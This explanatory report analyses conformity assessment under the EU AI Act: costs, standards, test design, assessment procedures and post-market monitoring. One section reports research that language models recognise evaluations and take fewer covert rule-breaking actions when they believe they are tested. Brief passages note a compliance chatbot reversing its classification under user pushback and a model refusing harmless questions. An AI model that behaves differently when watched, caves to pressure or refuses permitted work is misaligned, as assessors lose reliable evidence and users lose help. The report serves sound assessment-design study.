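The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists building knowledge inside the company and fitting the new duties into existing processes as two kinds of preparation for the AI Act. Its longer list of obstacles includes uncertainty and fear, tight deadlines, scarce resources, a lack of guidance or official contacts, duplicate documentation, and conflicting definitions across EU laws. The brief also records some positive attitudes, such as a preference for one EU-wide law over different national rules.

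Consultations suggest that companies want clearer instructions at least as much as lower costs. Niestadt reports that when the Commission consulted on simplifying its digital rules in autumn 2025, several business representatives wanted to change the timetable for high-risk AI. Small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Their association, SMEunited, wanted the duties to start only once standards and official guidance were available.

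Trade associations have an interest in later deadlines, but waiting can be sensible, because a developer that builds its tests before a standard exists may have to redo them. Other work can start without a standard, such as recording where data came from or measuring error rates separately for men and women. A company that postpones this too is probably saving money rather than avoiding wasted effort.

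The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68–204 million. That figure includes both the cost of avoidable confusion and money that developers would otherwise have spent on testing and monitoring, but the estimate does not separate the two.

Regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision, could provide measured costs instead of estimates. The Commission's November 2025 proposal included a legal basis for an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office. A sandbox would be most informative if the authority recorded the hours each company spent, the faults it found and the changes it made to its product. Even then, the results might be too optimistic, because companies that volunteer are likely to be better prepared and would get help that others do not.

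### What compliance checkers leave out

Small developers without a lawyer may rely on free online compliance checkers, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues studied 12 checkers and measured how much of the Act they cover.

| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 10 of 12 |
| Whether a system is high-risk (Article 6) | 10 of 12 |
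| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions and human oversight (Articles 9–11, 13 and 14) | 5 of 12 for each article |
| Logging (Article 12) | 4 of 12 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 of 12 |

Most checkers can therefore identify a CV program as high-risk, but they are much less likely to cover the work that follows. None of the six adaptive questionnaires covers Articles 9 to 15. That limit is reasonable for a tool meant only to classify systems, as long as users understand that they still have work to do after classification.

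The researchers also collected 48 reports from eight checkers, using six invented scenarios, including one about a CV-screening program. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate, because how the law applies often depends on facts the checker does not have. But the reports seldom gave practical steps. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 contained no specific instruction for the user.

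None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. In one conversation, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a developer who wanted a milder classification could get a wrong one by objecting in the same way.

One of the two people who rated the checkers works for a large testing and certification company, which could benefit if developers distrusted free tools. But the coverage figures are fairly easy to verify, and the researchers have published the reports they collected.

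### Ways to avoid the assessment

A developer can avoid the cost by keeping a product out of the EU. Tao and colleagues give the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced AI model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta acted rather than only saying it might, but its decision is weak evidence about conformity assessment. General-purpose models do not need such an assessment, and the uncertainty Meta cited could concern other laws, such as data protection. A company may also blame regulation for a decision it made partly for commercial reasons.

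Changing the product's description is cheaper. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so the developer of a program that ranks job applicants could market it as a tool for searching CVs. Removing the ranking as well might make the product safer, but the new description would change only the paperwork if the program still ranked applicants and employers used it as before.

A developer can also claim an exception because its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. In the example above, this would save a company with one product up to about €167,000 a year, while a company with fifty would save about €32,000 for each product it reclassified. Small companies therefore have a stronger financial reason to interpret the exceptions generously, and they are also the least likely to have a lawyer who would object.

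The Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems for which they claim an exception. Niestadt reports that two telecommunications associations supported this, while consumer and civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities opposed it. The final law kept the requirement, so researchers will be able to count the claims once the rules apply, and authorities can check a sample to see how many are justified.

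### Barriers or guardrails?

Scholars disagree about whether these costs will hold back useful products. Väyrynen and colleagues, cited in Niestadt's briefing, argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers". They say clear rules could help companies develop reliable AI with more confidence and make the public more willing to trust it. Other researchers cited in the briefing worry that the Act could slow innovation. Holst and colleagues, for example, found that certain transparency requirements may affect innovation, and called for clearer legal definitions.

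The guardrails view is most plausible for a developer that already tests its systems carefully. Such a developer would mostly need to add documentation, and competitors could no longer legally undercut it by skipping the tests. For a small company without a quality management system, the set-up cost is a barrier even if its product is good. If such companies leave the market, average safety could rise or fall, because the set-up cost depends on how a company is organised, not on how often its system makes mistakes.

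## Can standards and tests show that an AI system is safe?

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" remaining risk, and relies mostly on technical standards to define such terms precisely enough to check. Those standards are late, and the first one that gives companies a presumption of conformity covers how a developer organises its work. Developers therefore still have to choose their own tests for their systems, and the results depend heavily on what they measure and how many times they repeat the test.

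### Three years to the first standard

In June 2021 two European standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The Commission formally asked them for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act was still a draft then, and the Commission amended its request in 2025 to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August.

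The content of the draft standards caused part of the delay. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that these officials had found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment via a national standards body, and then a formal vote, which is another chance to object. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the measures let some standards skip the formal vote if national members voted in favour at the enquiry stage.

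CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, which covers quality management.

Most of the other standards were still drafts in July 2026, when the Luxembourg government listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The table shows the drafts most closely related to the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems.

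| Subject | Draft | Main article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

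EN 18286 does not cover the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so the maker of a face-recognition system must still use a notified body. The firm with the CV-screening program may assess itself whether or not it follows the standard. It can use EN 18286 to organise its work, but has to design its own bias and accuracy tests.

The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it was considering guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help developers choose a test but, unlike common specifications, would not give them a presumption of conformity.

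### What EN 18286 covers

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life cycle. The standard applies to every sector and is intended mainly for providers of high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023, and companies can have an outside body certify that they follow it. However, the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

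ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include anything that might upset an organisation's plans. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects people over 60, who never find out. A company that looks mainly for threats to its own business might rate this as a small risk, since no customer will leave and nobody will sue, but under the Act's definition it could be a large one.

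There are also practical gaps. In a webinar in July 2026, BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with what Article 17 demands.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with controls it can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
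| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certificates, so it gains if companies need both. But the gaps in its table match actual duties in Article 17. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its work, but would have to add the missing procedures and apply them to each product.

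Neither standard certifies how well an AI system performs. Suppose a competitor of the CV firm also follows EN 18286, and both companies require each new version to pass a bias test and a manager to sign the report before release. The CV firm requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 on 10,000 applicants, while its competitor accepts 0.60 on 200. An auditor of their quality management could confirm that each company followed its own procedure. The auditor might also question the weaker test, but an employer could not tell from a certificate which program treats women better.

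The same limitation appears in the Commission's own checklist, under which harmonised standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard cannot do that, because Article 17 regulates the company. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, nevertheless expects the standard to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It may do so, but only indirectly, and studies of safety management certificates in other industries have found mixed results.

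### A population, a metric and a threshold

An accuracy figure of 90% means little until we know whom the developer tested the program on and what counted as a mistake. The retrained CV program agreed with experienced recruiters on 90% of the test applicants, about 30% of whom were qualified. It rejected 23% of the qualified applicants and selected 4% of the unqualified ones. The table shows how its accuracy would change if those error rates stayed the same but customers received a different mix of applicants.

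| Share of applicants who are qualified | Accuracy of the CV program | Accuracy of a program that rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 40% |
| 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |

The CV program's accuracy is highest in the last row, where it is no more accurate than a program that rejects everyone. A provider that wanted a high figure could test on a vacancy that attracts many unsuitable people. The share of qualified applicants the program rejects would be a more useful metric, because it measures the harm directly and does not change with the proportion of applicants who are qualified.

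The threshold is harder to settle. If the firm lowers the program's cutoff, the program will reject fewer qualified people, but employers will have to interview more unqualified ones. A statistician can calculate how many extra interviews each avoided rejection would require, but not whether 23% is "appropriate", because that depends on how much those rejections matter compared with the employers' time.

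Robustness raises the same problem. The firm has to decide which disturbances to test, such as scanned pages or missing dates, and how far performance may fall. If scanning changes the program's decision on one in ten CVs, a test can measure that rate, but the firm still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

Under the Commission's checklist, tests should be reproducible and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard could largely achieve this by prescribing a metric, a minimum sample size and a way of reporting uncertainty. But the developer would still decide which results are acceptable unless the standard also set a numerical threshold, and setting one means deciding how many people it is acceptable for the system's mistakes to harm.

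### Right once or right every time

Developers also have to decide how many times to repeat a test. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a model that passes once may fail on the next attempt.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three close variants that changed details such as names or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

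The usual score is the share of all answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a much stricter one, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for the group is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a group. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 ÷ 24, or 96%. On the question with the mistake c is 5, so the chance is 5 ÷ 15, and the strict score for the whole group falls to 33%.

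| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 percentage points on a single try and by 29 points on the strict measure. An assessor who looked only at single-try accuracy could easily miss the larger gap.

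If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The 86% average is much higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few problems. Assessors can therefore find many failures by varying the test. With the CV program, they could submit the same career history in several layouts and check whether the ranking changes.

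The scores do not show how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. This makes the test harder for models than ordinary easy questions. We also don't know whether people would do better on the strict measure. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for a program that reads X-rays than for one that reads typed CVs.

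The study also shows how much scores depend on settings and scoring rules. When the researchers had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A provider could assess its product with a lot of reasoning and then sell it with less to save money. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer harmless questions, and its strict score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals did not count as failures. A test report is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the exact settings and explains how the tester scored each kind of response.

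### Do tests measure what their names suggest?

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. If the recruiters who judged the CV firm's test applicants undervalue people with unusual careers, a program that matches their judgments exactly will score 100% and undervalue those people too.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined the quality being tested, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, so chance could explain many of the reported differences. A developer who used one of these tests to show that a product was fair or safe might get a precise score that measured some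 other quality.

Models can also do well on a test because they have seen the questions before. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private to reduce this risk. Companies have to be able to read a harmonised standard, so if it contained a fixed set of questions, developers could train their models on them. A safer standard would describe how to build the test and leave the assessor to collect new examples. Two assessors might then get slightly different results, which conflicts somewhat with the Commission's wish for reproducible tests.

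### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

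In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

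Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it can. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The researchers also altered that reasoning, and covert actions became rarer when it showed more awareness of testing and more common when it showed less. The models in both studies are more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

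The danger is probably smaller for a program that only ranks CVs. The developer can test it on real applications in the same format that customers use, which leaves few clues that it is being tested, though invented CVs with obviously artificial names might reveal this. An AI agent that can send emails or change files is harder to test convincingly, because the assessor has to imitate a whole working environment. Assessors can partly address this problem by comparing test results with logs from actual use, but those logs exist only once the system is in use.

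### Who should decide what is good enough?

Standards are controversial because they deal with more than technical details such as sample sizes and file formats. A standard on bias, for example, also affects how much unequal treatment an employer's software may produce, and critics object that private organisations should not settle such questions behind closed doors.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes, disclose who employs its experts, and make consultants name their clients. The group relied partly on a 2016 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them.

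JTC 21's rules make outside scrutiny difficult. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders. Participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the Commission's representatives can see only which national standards body appointed an expert.

The European Commission defended the system in its reply, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge to write workable tests and are the main users of the standards. The Commission has strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, but applying those to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to let industry take part, but it does not explain why the public should not know which companies are taking part.

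The two sides also disagree about whether industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against industry dominance, but outsiders cannot use the platform that holds the results. Independents might include consultants with industry clients, and a count of experts does not show who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting.

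The EU pays some groups to take part in setting standards. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The trade unions' representative leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, runs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These are influential positions, but the Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

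Defenders also point out that the law takes precedence over standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after citation. Following a standard is voluntary, and authorities can still act against a system that follows one but breaks the law. However, the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the content and procedure comply with EU law. If a standard set an impact ratio of 0.80 as the minimum for hiring software, officials could ask whether that offered enough protection, but the standards committee would have chosen the initial figure.

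Public access to a standard now depends partly on the stage it has reached. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose certain harmonised standards because they formed part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal, which have included EN 18286 since October. But it argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The public therefore gains a right to read a standard only after its main choices have been made, and those choices stand unless someone reopens them.

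On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but cannot force the Commission to follow them. Many of the standards that matter most for fundamental rights, including the one on bias, were still being prepared, so greater openness could affect them.

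If neither the law nor a standard sets a threshold, each provider chooses its own, so taking these decisions away from standards committees would not by itself make the process more democratic. The Commission could instead set minimum results through common specifications, which need the involvement of member states' representatives, and let the committees decide how to measure those results. Politicians would then have to defend a figure such as 0.80 in public, which may be one reason the Act sets no such figure.

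## Which assessment procedures fit systems that change after approval?

Even a good test covers only the version tested. A lift stays much the same for decades, but a developer may retrain a face-recognition system every month, and a version that works well in one building may fail in another with worse lighting. How well an assessment procedure suits AI therefore depends on what the assessor examines and whether anyone checks the system again after approval.

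### What each module examines

Under Module A of the EU's 2008 template, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it conforms. The AI Act's internal control procedure is similar.

Under Module B, a notified body examines a design, usually with a sample product, and certifies it. Under Module C, the manufacturer is then responsible for making sure that everything it produces matches that design. This takes work in a toy factory, where someone might use the wrong plastic. But a software company can copy its program exactly, so Module C adds almost nothing until the company changes the program.

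Under Module F, a notified body checks finished products against a certified design, one by one or by sampling. Under Module G, it examines and tests a single product, such as a one-off installation. Using Module F to test copies of a program would be pointless because the copies are identical, but a notified body could use Module G to test a face-recognition system at the stadium that has installed it.

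Annex VII of the Act resembles Module H1, which combines a design examination with audits of the quality management system, including later visits. The table compares the modules on four properties of AI systems. Its entries are judgements based on what each procedure requires, not measured results.

| Procedure | Failures that only testing reveals | Dependence on data | Frequent updates | Behaviour that varies with the setting |
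|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration (A) | Found only if the manufacturer tests well | No outsider sees the data | Quick, but no outsider checks them | Found only if the manufacturer tests in that setting |
| Sample design (B with C) | An assessor can test one version | Visible mainly through the documentation | The certificate covers the version examined, so relevant changes need approval | One test setting may not represent the others |
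| Each product or a sample (F) | Repeats the same test on identical copies | Little attention to data | A new version needs new checks | Useful only if the assessor tests on site |
| Single unit (G) | An assessor can test the actual installation | Visible mainly through the documentation | Slow and expensive to repeat | Good for that site, but not for others |
| Quality system and design (H1, Annex VII) | An assessor can test the design | Annex VII gives access to training and test data | Audits cover how the company handles changes | Monitoring data from customers can reveal differences |

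H1 suits changing systems best because an assessor can't examine every future version but can examine how the company will test them. This relies on the company following its procedures when nobody is watching. TÜV Rheinland audited the breast-implant maker PIP for a decade without noticing that it was filling implants with industrial silicone. An assessor should therefore also test some versions without warning.

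### The case against borrowed procedures

For AI in products such as toys and lifts, the Act uses the assessment procedure in the product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues reviewed these laws and found module H1 only in those on lifts and cableways. Many products can use modules, including B, C, F and G, that don't require an audit of the quality management system.

A single inspection is inconclusive if a system keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. For example, a system might become more biased over time because it learns from its own earlier decisions. An assessor also needs to know how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and has to come back to check whether it does what it promised.

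The July 2026 amendments fixed much of this. The Commission had first proposed adding an audit of the quality management system but deleting the Act's rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would let some assessors audit a company without testing its system. In the final text, the European Union kept the documentation and testing rules and added both the audit and later surveillance. However, manufacturers who may assess their own products still face no outside audit.

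Another problem the amendments left in place is that AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, however much danger the AI adds. For example, EU law lets manufacturers of small leisure boats for sheltered waters assess their own boats. If one of them adds an AI system that steers around swimmers, the system is a safety component because its failure could kill someone. But it is not high-risk under the Act, because the boat needs no outside assessment. The manufacturer therefore has no duty under the Act to test the training data or monitor the system after sale.

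Custom-made medical devices are another example. Software that informs life-or-death decisions normally needs assessment by a notified body, but software made to order for one patient does not, so AI in it also falls outside the high-risk rules. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this and want them to correct it urgently.

Product laws can close such gaps themselves. The EU's machinery regulation requires an outside assessment for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, even if a similar machine without AI would not need one. Most of the other product laws have no such rule.

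### Does borrowing avoid double assessment?

The main argument for borrowing existing assessment procedures is that manufacturers should not have to pay two assessors to examine the same product. The Commission set out this aim in a 2020 white paper, before it drafted the Act. The aim is sensible, since an assessor who already understands lifts is well placed to judge what happens when a lift's software fails, and a separate procedure could repeat much of the work.

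But avoiding duplication only justifies combining assessments, and the July amendments show that legislators can do this by keeping one procedure and adding the missing AI checks to it. It does not justify the gap for the self-assessed boat, which has no outside assessment to duplicate.

A better defence of that gap is that product laws already sort products by danger, and requiring an outside assessment for every AI safety component would burden the makers of many harmless products. That could well be true of a simple sensor in a cheap appliance. But a trigger like the one in the machinery regulation would cover fewer components, and legislators could limit it to AI whose failure might cause serious injury.

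The four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if there were more outside assessment, although they state that their views are not necessarily its own. This interest matters little for their claims about which procedures the law allows, because anyone can check those against the legal texts. It matters more for their claim that audits of quality management systems would make AI safer, which they support with reasoning but not with data on faults that such audits have found.

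### Substantial modifications and planned changes

If every update needed a new outside assessment, developers might put off fixing faults to avoid the cost. At the €23,000 per assessment estimated in the Commission's supporting study, a developer that updated its system monthly would pay €276,000 a year. Without reassessment, however, a developer could get a cautious first version approved and then sell something quite different.

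Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This applies even if the system stays with the customer who already uses it. Replacing the model that recognises faces might count as a substantial modification, depending on what the provider had planned and how the new model performs, but fixing a spelling mistake in a menu would not.

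Under the Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider can therefore set limits within which the system may change.

A provider that uses Annex VII must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change needs a new assessment, and it has a financial reason to call the change minor.

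A customer who makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Under the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

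The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** The company lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a program on scans from a new type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** It explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results a new version must achieve.
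- **Impact assessment:** It sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan's protocol. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

The important difference is that the FDA reviews a company's plan for changes before the company can rely on it, whereas most providers of listed high-risk systems in the EU will write and approve their own. A lenient provider could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as unforeseen.

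Little evidence yet shows whether these plans make patients safer. Recall records will not answer this question because they omit ordinary software updates. A better study would compare devices with and without a plan on how quickly their makers fix known faults and how often updates worsen performance.

### One update within the plan and one outside it

Suppose a company sells a remote biometric identification system that compares football stadium visitors with photographs of 500 banned fans, in a country where this is legal. A false match means a guard stops the wrong person. The company declares a maximum of 1 false match per 10,000 visitors who are not banned, or about 4 at a game with 40,000 visitors.

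A notified body has approved the system and a plan for changing it. The plan lets the provider retrain the model on new images, but only for use in stadiums with lists of up to 500 people. Before each release, the provider must test the new version on 200,000 people who are not on the list, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below the ceiling.

The approved version made 8 false matches in this test, or 0.40 per 10,000. The provider then retrains the model to work better in poor light. The new version makes 9 false matches, or 0.45 per 10,000, with an interval from about 0.21 to 0.85. It also recognises 92% of banned fans in a separate test, up from 85%. The update stays within the plan, so the provider records the results and releases it without a new assessment.

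Next, the provider offers the same model to a supermarket chain that wants to recognise 50,000 suspected shoplifters. Nobody has changed the model, but the system now compares each visitor with a hundred times as many photographs. If mistakes on different photographs are independent and rare, the chance of a false match for each visitor is roughly

number of people on the list × chance of a false match per photograph

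In the stadium this chance was 0.000045, so the chance per photograph was 0.000045 ÷ 500, or about 9 in 100 million. With 50,000 photographs, the chance per visitor rises to 0.0045.

| | Approved version | Retrained for poor light | Offered to supermarkets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| False matches per 10,000 visitors | 0.40 | 0.45 | About 45 |
| False matches per 40,000 visitors | 1.6 | 1.8 | About 180 |
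| New assessment? | – | No | Yes |

The supermarket system would exceed the ceiling 45 times over. It would need a new assessment even with a lower error rate, because its intended purpose has changed. Developers therefore cannot decide whether an update is minor by counting changed lines of code.

A retrained model can stay below a ceiling on the overall false-match rate while exceeding it for one group. Suppose 20,000 of the people in the test have dark skin, and 5 of the model's 9 false matches involve them. Their rate is 2.5 per 10,000, well above the ceiling, although the overall rate is below it. Five cases could be due to chance, but a plan with only an overall ceiling would not require anyone to investigate. A better plan would set a ceiling for each group and require enough test images to check it.

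The ceiling on false matches should also stay fixed across updates. If the plan instead let each version make up to 10% more false matches than the one before, twelve monthly updates could more than triple the rate (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1) without breaking the rule.

### Repeated and continuous certification

Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a system with a listed use and five years for AI in a regulated product. The notified body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. A provider that updates its system every month could release 48 versions before a four-year certificate expires, so the periodic audits between renewals matter more than the renewal.

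Repeating an audit adds little unless the auditor examines the current version with new data, and some of New York's yearly bias audits seemed to reuse old data.

Continuous certification would go further by giving the assessor results while customers use the system. The certificate would stay valid only while those results stayed within agreed limits. Suppose new floodlights at the stadium raise the number of false matches from about 2 per match to 12. If the provider did not notice and an auditor came only once a year, the problem could last for 25 home matches, and guards would stop about 300 people by mistake. An assessor who received the figures after every match could act after the first match under the new lights.

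The data would be reliable only if guards recorded every false match, and the stadium might prefer not to report embarrassing mistakes. These records also cannot show how many banned fans walked in unrecognised. To estimate that, the provider could add photographs of its own staff to the list and send those staff through the gates.

Live data could also make assessors too confident in whatever is easiest to count, and a hiring program produces no such quick signal. The case for continuous certification relies mostly on reasoning like this because there is little experience of using it with high-risk AI.

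### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring by the provider is a weaker but more widely applicable alternative. The AI Act requires it for all high-risk systems, including those that no notified body assesses. However, Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control includes only a one-time check of the monitoring arrangements. Under Annex VII, by contrast, a notified body returns to check whether the provider still follows its quality management system, which includes monitoring.

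The July 2026 amendments also gave providers more freedom over what to monitor. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for monitoring plans but will now publish a voluntary one. The European Union said this would let providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. That flexibility is reasonable for products as different as exam-marking software and face recognition, but authorities will find it harder to compare two hiring programs if one provider counts complaints and the other measures error rates.

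California's rules for driverless cars show how much the choice of measure matters. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, including as a precaution. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has replaced these reports with a narrower count of the times the driver took over because the system could not drive reliably. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious company whose drivers took over often could look worse than a reckless one. But companies in the industry wanted the change, and the new count depends more on their own judgement of what went wrong.

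Monitoring can find problems that no test before sale would reveal, but it protects people only if someone acts on the results.

### Permission that can be narrowed

An authority that can only approve or ban a product may hesitate to act when the product works well in most places. California can instead restrict where a driverless car may go, and in November 2026 it used this power against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

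California permits autonomous vehicles in stages. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a company must test with a human safety driver before it can test without one, and cars must complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. The California DMV announced these rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

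A company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe enough for the roads and conditions they will drive in. The California DMV expects companies to keep refining this argument for as long as they use the system. The DMV collects monthly or quarterly data, can demand information about particular incidents, and requires a new application when a company wants to change the conditions under which it tests driverless cars.

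KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV can respond to repeated or serious violations in steps, up to suspending or revoking a company's permission. It has used the strongest of these powers before. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly.

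On 18 May 2026 some Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in several cities. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, describes a voluntary six-week recall in which Waymo updated the software to better handle construction and emergency closures. At the end of July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways.

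In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, near San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction covers testing as well as passenger rides (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

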